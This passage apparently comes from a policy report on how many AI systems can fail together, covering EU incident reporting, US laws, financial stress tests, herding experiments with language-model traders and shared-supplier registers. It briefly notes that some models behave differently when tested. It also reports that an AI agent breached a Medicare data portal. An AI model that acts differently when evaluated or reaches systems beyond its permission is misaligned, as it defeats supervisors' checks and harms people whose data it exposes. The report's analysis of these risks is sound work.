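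Another problem is that the draft's test of cause can miss harm that several systems cause together. An incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. In the credit card example, five lenders' systems closed a borrower's unused cards, which raised the share of available credit in use to 100%. Suppose a mortgage lender then refuses the borrower because this share is above 75%. If any one of the five systems had left its card open, the share would still have been 80% and the lender would still have refused, so none of the systems counts as a cause.

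Perhaps none of the five systems had an incident, since they all did what their designers intended. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as stated in the documentation.

### Harm that incident reports miss

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the draft guidance assumes an incident involves one system and one event, so it misses harm that emerges from interactions between systems or builds up over time. They cite pricing algorithms at German fuel stations, which reacted to each other until prices rose, without any agreement to raise them. They want the guidance to recognise interactions explicitly and to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a way to report harm.

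The criticism of the draft is mostly right. The draft covers indirect harm, such as when a doctor relies on a wrong AI analysis, but all its examples start with one system. However, better guidance could not bring the fuel example under Article 73, because setting fuel prices is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III, and the Commission cannot add a use to the law by explaining what an "incident" is. Guidance could help more with credit scoring, where the systems are already classed as high-risk and the main obstacle is counting and connecting their effects.

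Reports from outsiders would help with diffuse harm too. A self-employed applicant usually sees only one refusal, but an advice centre might see 50 similar cases from six lenders. Under the Code, providers of advanced models are already asked to tell users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents, and to check sources such as news reports and social media. The draft for high-risk systems includes nothing comparable.

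Even when providers report incidents, they may report to different authorities. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate Commission template for incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. Suppose an advanced language model misreads bank statements and the lenders' credit model then rejects thousands of applicants. The language model's provider would report to the AI Office, and the credit model's provider would report to authorities in each country where the harm occurred. Someone would have to notice that both reports concern the same cascade.

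Supervisors also hear little about cascades that end early. The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Providers must report data on near misses only if they are connected to a serious incident that did happen. In the earlier branching example, where each failure caused an average of 0.9 more, about 81% of cascades would stop before reaching ten failures. A supervisor who heard only about the rest would miss these smaller cascades, which could have shown how failures were spreading before a large one occurred.

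In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Until then, the government could not warn the operators of similar portals to check their records for the same activity. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

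The Code's five-day deadline might not have helped if the breach had happened in Europe. It applies only to "serious" cybersecurity breaches, and a provider could argue that a breach with minor effects doesn't qualify. The five days also start only once the provider knows that its model was involved, so a provider that took three months to find out could still report on time. Short deadlines therefore need to come with a duty to look for incidents and enough logging to trace an agent's actions to its provider.

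### American rules and international guidance

California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". The statute limits the term to risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

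The words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates. A hundred separate failures that each caused $20 million in damage would total $2 billion without meeting the definition. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, covers similar developers and risks but allows only 72 hours for reports. Both laws deal with extreme harm from one developer's model, so neither would require anyone to examine the ten lenders.

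The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Outside auditors could catch problems that a company would prefer to overlook, but an auditor who examines only one company may not find that others share its data centre or software supplier. Auditors would have to compare results to find these shared dependencies, and the standards due in January could require them to do so.

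NIST's 2023 framework covers a broader range of harms, including damage to the global financial system, supply chains and "interrelated systems". One of its outcomes is that an organisation has contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party AI or data. Each of the ten lenders could achieve this outcome by hiring the review firm, but all ten would then depend on the same inadequate backup, which can make the market more fragile even though each lender has followed the framework.

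ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives voluntary guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. An assessor who follows it looks beyond the organisation's own losses and could identify self-employed people as a group that the credit model harms. But the assessment starts from one system and its foreseeable uses, so it focuses on harm caused by that system rather than by many systems together.

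| Rule or guidance | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | How other systems come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 and the Code | One advanced general-purpose model | Its provider | Interactions are a possible source of systemic risk |
| Article 72(2) | One high-risk system in use | Its provider | Analysis of interactions "where relevant" |
| Draft prEN 18228 | One AI system | Its provider | Mainly through foreseeable misuse |
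| NIST framework | An organisation's AI | The organisation | Plans for third-party failures |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | One AI system and its uses | The organisation | Effects on groups and society |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | One developer's most advanced models | The developer | Only if its model materially contributes to extreme harm |
| White House accord | One company's internal controls | The company and its auditor | Depends on standards due in January 2027 |

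### Should deployers assess more than their own use?

None of these rules requires a deployer such as a lender to assess the whole market, and there is a good argument for keeping it that way. A lender knows its applicants, its staff and what happens after a refusal, so it can trace a specific harm back to causes it controls, but it cannot see the other nine lenders' contracts. If a law required it to assess every risk that AI might pose to the credit market, the lender would probably hire a consultant to write a long report based on guesses, and might spend less time on its own underwriters.

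A company that assesses risks to society must decide which harms matter and how much of each is acceptable, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Public authorities, affected groups and independent experts have a better democratic claim to make those decisions. They can start with a harm, such as self-employed people losing access to credit, and map all the organisations that contribute to it. Deployers would then assess their own uses with help from outsiders. US federal agencies already follow guidance that focuses on particular uses of AI.

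One argument for wider duties is that if each firm assesses only its own systems, the risks they share can go unassessed. All ten lenders could assess their own use of the model well without anyone assessing the shared backup. Public authorities could map these dependencies only if firms gave them the information. Large firms may also create risks through their size alone. The EU's Digital Services Act therefore requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks from the design and use of their services, including effects on elections and public health that no individual user could measure.

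Methods for a wider assessment also exist. Wisakanto and colleagues, who designed one for general-purpose AI, warn that the effects of interacting AI systems are difficult to predict by studying each system alone. A provider with thousands of business customers can reasonably do some of this wider assessment, but a small lender with one purchased model can do little of it.

The dispute becomes easier to resolve if assessing a risk is separate from supplying the facts needed to assess it. For the ten lenders, the useful facts are scattered:

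| Who | What they know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Each lender | Its applicants, its staff and its backup | How it uses the score |
| The provider | Which lenders use the model, and how the model works | The model and its instructions |
| The review firm | How many lenders rely on it | Its staffing, and how many clients it accepts |
| A supervisor | Whatever it has the power to demand | The rules for all the lenders it supervises |

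The strong argument against making a lender judge the whole market does not apply to asking it which model and backup it uses, which it could answer in a few lines. The review firm is the only organisation in the table that already knows about the shared backup, but the AI Act gives it no duties because it neither provides nor uses the model. A supervisor could discover the shared backup by asking all ten lenders the same question and comparing their answers. Financial supervisors already have the power to do this, unlike supervisors in most other industries that use AI.

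## How financial supervisors test for AI failures in a crisis

A supervisor can ask all ten lenders about their model and their backup, and can also make them work out how they would cope with a recession. Financial supervision has two layers: supervisors check how each firm controls its own models, and central banks study how firms and markets affect one another. *The Mills Review*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), suggests that the second layer will matter more. It expects risks to move from harm within one firm towards system-wide harm as firms let AI take actions instead of only recommending them.

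### Rules for one bank's models

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set the pattern for the first layer in 2011 with guidance known as SR 11-7. SR 11-7 treated models as a source of risk in themselves, because a bank can lose money by relying on a wrong model or by misusing a sound one. People who had not built a model were supposed to check its design, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with outcomes.

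SR 11-7 also covered common causes of failure. It told banks to consider their models together, since several models that rely on the same data or assumptions can fail at the same time. A bank whose mortgage, credit card and car loan models used the same faulty income figure would have had to look for that connection, but the guidance did not require it to check whether other banks used the figure too.

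The Bank of England's equivalent is SS1/23, a 2023 supervisory statement that sets out principles for identifying, governing, developing and validating models and for mitigating their risks. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability describes the principles as technology-agnostic, though the Bank deliberately included factors relevant to AI. In October 2025, supervisors and large firms' chief risk officers discussed how to apply the principles to AI, covering overfitting, independent validation and monitoring.

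The part on mitigation covers adjusting a model's output by hand, which a bank can do quickly in a crisis when it has reason to think the model is wrong. If interest rates jump, a lender could raise the predicted default rate for its low-risk band from 2% to 4%, then correct it once it sees how many borrowers default. This is much faster than retraining the model, but the new rate depends on the lender's judgement.

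Supervisors set stress tests, and a bank can get a misleading result if it uses the model being tested to predict defaults in the scenario. For example, if the scenario combines a riskier mix of applicants with a doubled default rate for each type of applicant, the credit model will pick up only the change in the mix and predict an overall default rate of 6% instead of 12%. The bank needs to take the new default rates from the scenario or from an earlier recession.

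In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from the G20 countries, opened a consultation on 12 "sound practices" for firms adopting AI. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) lists management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management among their subjects. Bailey (2026), the Bank of England's governor, adds that one practice covers cyber risk and includes early lessons from the most advanced models. The FSB cannot impose rules, so each country's authorities decide what to do with the practices. The practices are addressed to individual institutions, although the FSB's job is to monitor the whole financial system.

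### How a price fall becomes forced selling

An ordinary stress test uses a fixed scenario. Each bank estimates how a fall in prices would affect it, but nobody estimates how the banks' combined reactions would then affect prices, even though that effect can be the largest part of the damage.

Suppose ten investment funds each own €100 million of the same bond, bought with €20 million of investors' money and €80 million of loans. Each fund's risk model limits its holdings to five times the investors' money. If bad news lowers the bond's price by 5%, each fund loses €5 million, leaving it with €95 million of bonds and €15 million of investors' money. Its limit is now €75 million (5 × €15 million), so it has to sell €20 million of bonds, or €4 for every €1 it lost.

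If each €100 million of sales lowers the price by another 1%, the selling continues:

| Round | Price falls by | Each fund loses | Each fund sells | All ten sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | €5m | €20m | €200m |
| 2 | 2% | €1.5m | €6m | €60m |
| 3 | 0.6% | €0.4m | €1.6m | €16m |
| 4 | 0.16% | €0.1m | €0.4m | €4m |

The price falls about 7.7% in total. If only one fund had used this rule, its sales would have made hardly any difference, and the price would have fallen about 5.2%. A risk manager who tested the rule at one fund would conclude, correctly, that it protects the fund and barely moves the market.

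The outcome also depends on how many buyers are left. If buyers are scarce and each €100 million of sales lowers the price by 2.5%, the same bad news leads to a total fall of about 16%, even though none of the funds has changed its model.

Funds can get into this position without any AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes hedge funds that use a lot of borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. The Bank's market intelligence suggests that such funds contributed to a rise in French bond yields by cutting their positions. (A bond's yield rises when its price falls.) The effect on other markets was limited. The Bank expects that in a severe crisis the same behaviour could disrupt markets and pass losses to the banks that lent to the funds.

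AI could make the funds' reactions faster and more alike. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a June speech, the deputy governor warned that AI agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility under stress. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, made a similar assessment in November. Business Quarter reports that the committee thinks widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond, even if every agent works as intended. For example, a bank might have days to react when savers move their money to get a better interest rate, but only minutes if AI agents move it for them all at once.

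### The flash crash of 2010

Trading programs had already produced a cascade like this in the United States on 6 May 2010. That afternoon, with investors already nervous, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

US market regulators described what followed in a joint report later that year. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster, even though few buyers remained who would hold on to the contracts. The futures price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading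 in the contract for five seconds, after which buyers returned and the price began to recover.

Selling in proportion to volume is normally cautious, because high volume usually means there are many buyers. That afternoon, volume was high because the same contracts were changing hands repeatedly. This was a concept shift that lasted only minutes, during which high volume no longer meant what the program's designers had assumed. Testing the program on its own, with data from ordinary days, would not have revealed this problem.

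The explanation remains disputed. Some researchers think the regulators gave the selling program too much weight, and US prosecutors later accused a trader in London of contributing to the fall with fake orders. The value of the pause is less disputed.

Breeden has raised the possibility of similar guardrails for AI, such as circuit breakers or "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a meltdown. A five-second pause worked in 2010 because buyers were willing to come back. A longer stop would shut out AI buyers as well as AI sellers, and a fund that had to repay a loan that day might sell other assets, which would move the problem to another market.

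### How independent the agents are

How urgent this is depends on what financial firms let AI agents do. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey of the subject that the Bank has run with the FCA. Business Quarter gives these results from October for the firms that answered the full survey:

| What the agents may do | Share of firms using them |
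|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can use several kinds of agent. They are shares of firms, not trades, so they don't measure how much money the agents control. If the 2% included one very large fund, its agents could matter more than those of many small firms.

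The 80% figure is not entirely reassuring either. If analysts at ten funds ask the same language model whether to sell, and usually follow its advice, the funds still sell together even though people control every decision.

The Financial Policy Committee believes that firms have so far made limited use of AI agents in the most important financial functions. It wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority, and clearer answers about who is liable when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Firms will need to record which system started a transaction, for whom and with what permission. These records would also help supervisors reconstruct a cascade.

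### The dispute over AI stress tests

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Financial Policy Committee, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall said the job for the moment was to monitor. In January 2026, the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach and called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks".

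Breeden rejected the description in a letter of 1 April, which lawmakers published later that month, and gave three examples of the Bank's work. The Bank was analysing scenarios for how AI might affect the economy and markets, and would use them to check that its wider stress tests covered a broad enough range of outcomes. It was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. It was also simulating AI trading agents with other central banks to learn when the agents might herd.

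This answered the charge of waiting well but only partly addressed the recommendation. The Bank does the scenario analysis internally, and the simulations use software agents instead of real firms. Firms do take part in the cyber and operational tests, but those cover attacks and outages. None of the three would require a fund to show how it would cope if other funds' AI agents all began to sell.

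The Bank already has a suitable method, the system-wide exploratory scenario. Banks, funds and other firms report what they would do in a crisis, then learn in later rounds how the other firms' actions have changed the crisis. In the bond example, no fund could produce the second row of the table alone. Under this method, each of the ten funds would first report a sale of €20 million. The Bank would add these up to €200 million, estimate a further 2% price fall and ask the funds what they would do next.

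The Bank has not decided whether to use this method for AI. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried in Claims Journal in October 2026, cites a person familiar with the matter who said AI was one option for the next system-wide exercise. A second source said the Bank had made no decision, and a third said there were other options. The Bank has been more definite about operational failures. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes several exercises, which the table lists alongside the system-wide ones.

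| Exercise | What goes wrong | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide simulation | A global cloud provider suffers disruption | October 2026 |
| Exercise for financial authorities | Several incidents involving advanced AI happen at once | Planned for December 2026 |
| Cyber and operational resilience stress test | Advanced AI causes disruption at financial firms | 2027 |
| Current system-wide exercise | A deep global recession hits private markets, and AI companies lose value | Due to end in 2027 |
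| Next system-wide exercise | AI is one option | Undecided |

The current system-wide exercise includes a fall in the value of investments in AI. A fund could pass that part of the test without knowing how its own AI trading agents would behave.

One argument for the Bank's caution is that a stress test needs a scenario participants find believable, and nobody has yet seen AI agents trade through a real crisis. A badly designed test could also give firms false confidence. The argument for starting soon is that these exercises are slow. If the Bank waits until agents control a large share of trading, it may not have results for another year or more. Breeden told Parliament in April that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly".

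AI agents would also complicate the method. A human fund manager can tell the Bank what the fund would do after a 5% fall, but a manager who leaves that decision to an agent may have to run the agent through the scenario to find out. The result could change with the next version of the model. Some models also behave differently when they are tested, so in the worst case an agent would hold its bonds in the exercise but sell them in a real crisis.

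### Failures that begin with repairs

The operational tests cover a threat that supervisors consider more immediate. Advanced models are good at finding flaws in software, and attackers could use them to break into many banks through a product those banks share. In research by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of the financial firms that responded expected such abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

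Bailey's letter to the Treasury Committee in July 2026 describes how AI could cause widespread disruption without any attack. When AI finds more software flaws, firms and their suppliers have to install more patches, with less time to test them. Suppose each patch has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage. A bank that installs 100 patches a month has about a 10% chance of at least one outage that month. If the number rises to 500, the chance is about 39%, and hurried testing would probably raise it further by making each patch riskier.

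A patch from a shared supplier can also disrupt many firms on the same day, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. Bailey therefore expects the Bank's tests to focus more on disruption at several firms at once and throughout the technology supply chain. Until now, many firms could reasonably plan for an outage that affected only them.

Supervisors are also considering stronger fallbacks. One is a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm reconstructs its core systems from nothing in an isolated environment. Another is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service while a firm is down. Breeden cites Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022, as a model for letting one institution take over another's basic functions. These shared arrangements need enough capacity for several failures at once, or they will have the same weakness as the ten lenders'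 review firm.

### Whether language models follow the herd

One reason to test trading agents is the fear that they will copy one another. Hansen and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, found in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* that language models copied one another less than people did. They repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 financial professionals, using 32 AI agents instead. Each agent's behaviour was the average response of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

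The traders buy and sell an asset whose price starts at 50. If an "information event" has occurred, the asset's true value is either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Informed traders then receive a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad news, which is right 70% of the time. They also see all previous trades. They decide whether to buy, sell or do nothing for each possible signal, and an automatic market maker adjusts the price after each trade.

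In one version, everybody knows that an event has occurred. The price then already reflects what earlier traders knew, so traders do best by following their own private signal. In the other version, there is a 15% chance of an event. If one happens, informed traders know about it and know that 95% of the other traders are informed too. The market maker doesn't know whether an event has happened, and so treats each trade as having only about a 14% chance of coming from an informed trader (0.15 × 0.95). The price therefore moves too little, and following the crowd can be profitable.

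The model's own formulas show how quickly this happens. After two purchases, the market maker sets a price of about 58. For an informed trader, each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.26, and a blue signal multiplies them by 3/7. The odds are then

2.26² × 3/7 ≈ 2.19 to 1

which is a probability of about 69%. The trader should value the asset at 69 and buy it at 58, despite having received bad news.

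The results for this second version were:

| Decisions | Human professionals | Language models | Models guided to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the private signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Followed the crowd regardless of the signal | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Traded against the crowd regardless of the signal | 2.4% | 0% | 6.6% |

The remaining decisions included doing nothing and following only one of the two signals. In the first version, where herding is never beneficial, people followed the crowd in 4.9% of decisions, and the models again never did. Because people rarely herded either, they differ from the models less than one would conclude from the figures for following the signal.

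The models avoided herding partly because they mistakenly ignored earlier trades when valuing the asset. In one case, after four purchases and one sale had raised the price to 62, Claude 3.7 considered what to do with a blue signal. It valued the asset at 30 based on the signal alone and decided to sell. The correct value, given the earlier trades, was 83.

The last column of the table shows the results when Hansen and Lee gave the models extra guidance on making optimal decisions, to approximate the adjustments a financial firm would probably make. Almost half of the models' decisions now followed the crowd, and the average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. Situations in which herding would be profitable rose from 37% to 82% of decisions, probably because agents that copy earlier trades give later agents a longer run to follow. A trading firm therefore has a strong reason to remove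 the models' reluctance to follow the crowd, which had made them look safe.

In another variation, the models followed their signals 98.5% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad news. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, this fell to 50.8%, and in 25% of decisions the models bought on bad news and sold on good news. The models had absorbed a human association from their training data. Unusual conditions that change the meaning of familiar signals could mislead many agents in the same way.

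### Acting alike without copying

Hansen and Lee define herding as ignoring private information to follow the market. They leave aside the case where traders act alike because they have the same information. This case matters a great deal for AI, because agents built on the same model and reading the same news may reach the same view independently.

Suppose ten traders follow their own signals, each right 70% of the time, and the asset is in fact worthless. If the signals are independent, about seven sell and three buy, and the chance that all ten sell is under 3% (0.7¹⁰). If all ten rely on one model's reading of the news, the chance that they all sell rises to 70%, and there is a 30% chance that they all buy. In both cases, the experiment would record perfectly rational traders and no herding.

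Other experiments support this distinction. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) placed language models in a market where human subjects typically produce bubbles and crashes. The models generally kept prices near the asset's underlying value, but they ended with more similar portfolios than people did, which suggests less variety in their strategies. That similarity does little harm in a quiet market, but in the bond example it turned a 5% fall into one of 7.7%.

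Some researchers found less stability. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that markets with language-model traders can behave in many ways, that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form, and that models trying to maximise earnings may increase volatility. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), the traders in an all-AI simulated market showed human-like behaviour. That paper suggests that regulators could require "cognitive guardrails", which are instructions in the agents' prompts that steady the market. Hansen and Lee's results give reason to doubt that this would be enough by itself, because a firm could earn more by changing the prompt back.

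These findings don't directly contradict one another, because the experiments used different markets and instructions. Changing only the instructions took Hansen and Lee's agents from no herding to herding in almost half of decisions. The experiments also used models that are now several generations old. A supervisor can't safely infer from any one of these studies how the agents at real funds would behave.

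### Project Logos

In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents act as portfolio managers, deciding how to divide money among investments. The researchers compare them, under the same controlled conditions, with managers that follow fixed rules.

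The comparison helps researchers find the cause of any joint movement. If both types of manager sell at the same moment, the cause may be the market's rules or the size of the shock. If only the language-model managers sell together, the cause is more likely to be the models or their instructions. The researchers can then give the agents different models, information or limits and see which change stops the joint selling.

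The topics on a poster for BIS's *Project Logos* include the agents' behaviour under stress and uncertainty, and ways to influence that behaviour. Breeden has suggested building public policy aims into the agents' objectives. For example, a fund's agent could sell more slowly in a falling market and accept a slightly lower return. A fund that did this alone would lose money to faster rivals, so supervisors would probably have to require it of every fund.

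The project was still running in November 2026. It is due to produce a working prototype and a report on how the agents behave, but BIS lists no results yet. Even good results would describe only agents the researchers designed, so supervisors would still need to know which models, prompts and limits real funds use.

### Suppliers that many firms share

Supervisors traditionally had little direct power over the technology companies that banks depend on. They could tell each bank to manage its suppliers, but a single bank has little influence over a global cloud provider. The UK's regime for critical third parties now lets HM Treasury, the finance ministry, designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee the services that supplier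 provides to financial firms. Their rules date from November 2024 and cover AI companies as well as cloud providers.

The Treasury Committee called on HM Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and said it did not understand why the Treasury had been "so slow" to use its powers. Breeden confirmed in a letter of 1 April that the Treasury had not yet designated any providers and was still gathering evidence. On 9 July, Bailey wrote that designations were expected "in the next few days", but did not name any companies.

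The regime is better suited to the risk of common-cause failure than most AI rules are, because a supplier qualifies based on how many firms rely on it and how important those firms are. It can also cover AI models that nobody would class as dangerous in themselves. The supplier of a modest language model that sorted payments for most of the country's banks could qualify, while the supplier of a far more capable model that few firms used would not.

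However, the threshold is high. If the ten lenders were British, the company behind their credit model could fail without endangering the financial system, and so could their review firm. Bailey acknowledges that some important suppliers will fall below the threshold and expects firms to manage those risks themselves. Each lender would then again examine only its own contract with the review firm.

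## Requirements that could close the gaps

A supervisor with no power over the lenders' suppliers can still ask more of the lenders. Financial authorities, researchers and advocacy groups have proposed six kinds of requirement that would help, some for finance and others for AI in general. Few organisations have tried them on AI, so most of the evidence comes from older industries.

### Events that end an assessment's validity

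An assessor can list the events that would end an assessment's validity instead of setting an expiry date, since an event such as a recession may come long before that date. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes a version of this approach for advanced AI and national security. Before release, the provider would write down the claims on which its safety case rests. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, which the provider would have to report to a government agency.

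For the credit model, one such claim is that 2% of low-risk applicants default. A jump in unemployment makes that figure less reliable even if nobody has changed the model, but the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only when somebody modifies the system.

Financial authorities have proposed milder versions. The June consultation draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) suggests that firms set performance thresholds before they see results and adjust their checks after significant changes in real-world conditions. A Reserve Bank of India (RBI) committee recommended red teaming riskier systems at least twice a year and whenever their operating environment changes. The RBI has since drafted its own guidance. The Star's *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks* (2026) reports that a lender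 that found a model's risk excessive would have to report to its board's risk committee, and add controls or restrict, repair or retire the model.

Nuclear operators have worked with stricter limits for decades. A US reactor's licence lists "limiting conditions for operation", such as how many backup pumps must be working. If the plant no longer meets a condition, the operator must follow a prescribed remedy or shut the reactor down, even though nothing has gone wrong. Engineers understand pumps better than anyone understands the link between the economy and loan defaults, so breaching a lender's limits should usually lead to a review instead of a shutdown.

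A requirement for the ten lenders could read:

The provider must state the default rate it expects in each band. When the three-month average of the national unemployment rate reaches 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the past 12 months, every lender must review those rates within ten working days and send its findings to the provider and the supervisor. A lender may not increase its monthly lending until it has sent these findings.

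The economist Claudia Sahm proposed this threshold in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households in a recession. Suppose unemployment is steady at 5%, then rises by 0.4 points a month. The three-month average goes from 5% to 5.1%, 5.4% and 5.8%, so the third month's figure sets off the trigger. If publication takes a month, the lender gets its warning after about four months.

The CUSUM alarm described earlier, which relied on completed default records, took about 14 months to go off. If default rates double as soon as unemployment starts to rise, the trigger gives a lender that makes 1,000 loans a month ten more months to respond. Without it, the lender would make 10,000 loans at the wrong interest rates in those ten months, with about 400 unexpected defaults.

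The trigger will sometimes give false alarms. The United States crossed Sahm's threshold in 2024, and no recession followed. But if a review costs €50,000 and each unexpected default costs €5,000, a review that prevents 400 defaults saves €2 million. At that rate, the reviews break even if one warning in 40 is real.

A lender also shouldn't adjust its predictions by a fixed rule. US unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020, but government support and payment pauses kept many borrowers from defaulting. A rule that doubled the predicted default rates would have denied loans to many people who went on to repay. The sample requirement therefore lets the lender set the new rates, and the lender could consult figures on missed first payments and records from earlier recessions.

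GFMA (2026), a global association for financial firms, generally supports the Financial Stability Board's practices but doesn't want supervisors to turn them into prescriptive rules. A supervisor could meet this objection by letting each lender propose its own trigger. However, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute cites research showing that companies' internal routines can filter out the risk information that regulators most want. A public statistic is harder to filter, and a small lender can follow it without hiring a statistician.

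### Fallbacks that people have rehearsed

A shared trigger creates a new danger because it goes off at all ten lenders on the same day. If they all switched off the model, they would send about 500 applications a day to a review firm that can handle 100. Anyone who requires lenders to have a fallback also has to check that they can all use it at the same time.

The Indian committee recommended that institutions run drills for this kind of crisis, including simulations of data drift and concept drift. It distinguished ordinary outages from cases in which a model keeps running but produces unreliable outputs. In those cases, the model should be able to mark itself "unavailable" and start the backup process. Institutions should also have people check a sample of AI decisions, perhaps 1%, to catch failures that set off no alarm.

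A 1% sample suits large banks better than small lenders. A bank that makes 100,000 decisions a month would check 1,000 of them, enough to notice if the share of wrong decisions rose from 5% to 8%. A lender with 1,000 applications would check ten, and at a 5% error rate it would have a 60% chance of finding no errors. A fixed minimum number of checks would work better for small firms, but it would cost them more per loan. Reviewers can only catch errors that are visible on the day, such as a misread payslip, so they would miss a change in next year's defaults.

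Telecoms companies have learned that an informal promise of help may not be enough. In July 2022, a faulty update took down the network of the Canadian carrier Rogers for most of a day. Competitors offered help, but Rogers later told the regulator that none of them could have carried its mobile customers, who numbered more than ten million. The large carriers then signed an agreement on emergency roaming and mutual assistance.

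US nuclear plants go further and hold a full emergency exercise with state and local authorities every two years, which federal officials evaluate. Serious accidents are too rare to show how many the exercises prevent, but they do reveal whether the people involved can work together. The lenders could do something similar:

On one working day a year, chosen by the supervisor, all lenders that share a model or a backup must treat the model as unreliable. They must send copies of that day's applications to the backup and report how many it decided and how long each decision took. The model's decisions still apply to customers.

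All ten lenders need to hold the drill on the same day. If each chose a different day, the review firm would receive only 50 applications at a time and pass all ten tests. If all 500 arrived on one day, it would fall behind by the afternoon. At €20 per review, covering all 500 would cost each lender €1,000.

Fixing the problem would cost much more than finding it. If one underwriter can review 20 applications a day, the firm needs 20 more underwriters to handle all 500. At €50,000 each, they would cost €1 million a year and usually have little to do. It would be cheaper for each lender to send only the ten applications closest to its cut-off, which adds up to exactly 100. The lender could decide the others with a simple rule based on income and debts, and lend smaller amounts until the model is reliable again.

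Such partial measures also address the concern that a coordinated shutdown could itself cause a crisis. If all ten lenders stopped lending in a recession, people who needed to refinance would default, which would make the recession worse. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes a range of "kill switches", from a complete stop to a gradual handover from the AI system to people. For a credit model, adjusting default rates and making smaller loans will usually do less harm than stopping it completely. But an AI agent that is sending customers' money to the wrong accounts should be stopped completely.

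### Registers of shared models and suppliers

Setting a common date for a drill requires knowing which lenders share a backup. The Indian committee proposed that each financial institution keep a register of its AI systems, their uses, their outside suppliers and data sources, and customers' complaints about them, and update it every six months. Regulators would then collect a minimum set of this information in a register for the whole sector, which they could use to look for firms whose models are likely to fail or act together. The Financial Stability Board also suggests that firms use registers to record their dependence on AI suppliers.

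A few answers from each lender would be enough to expose the problems in the running example:

| Question | Each lender's answer | What the ten answers show together |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and version do you use? | The same one | A single flaw can reach all ten |
| Who takes over if it fails? | The same review firm | The lenders share a backup |
| How many applications a day would you send? | 50 | The firm needs capacity for 500 |

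A supervisor could summarise a larger register with the chance that two randomly chosen loans depend on the same supplier:

C = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

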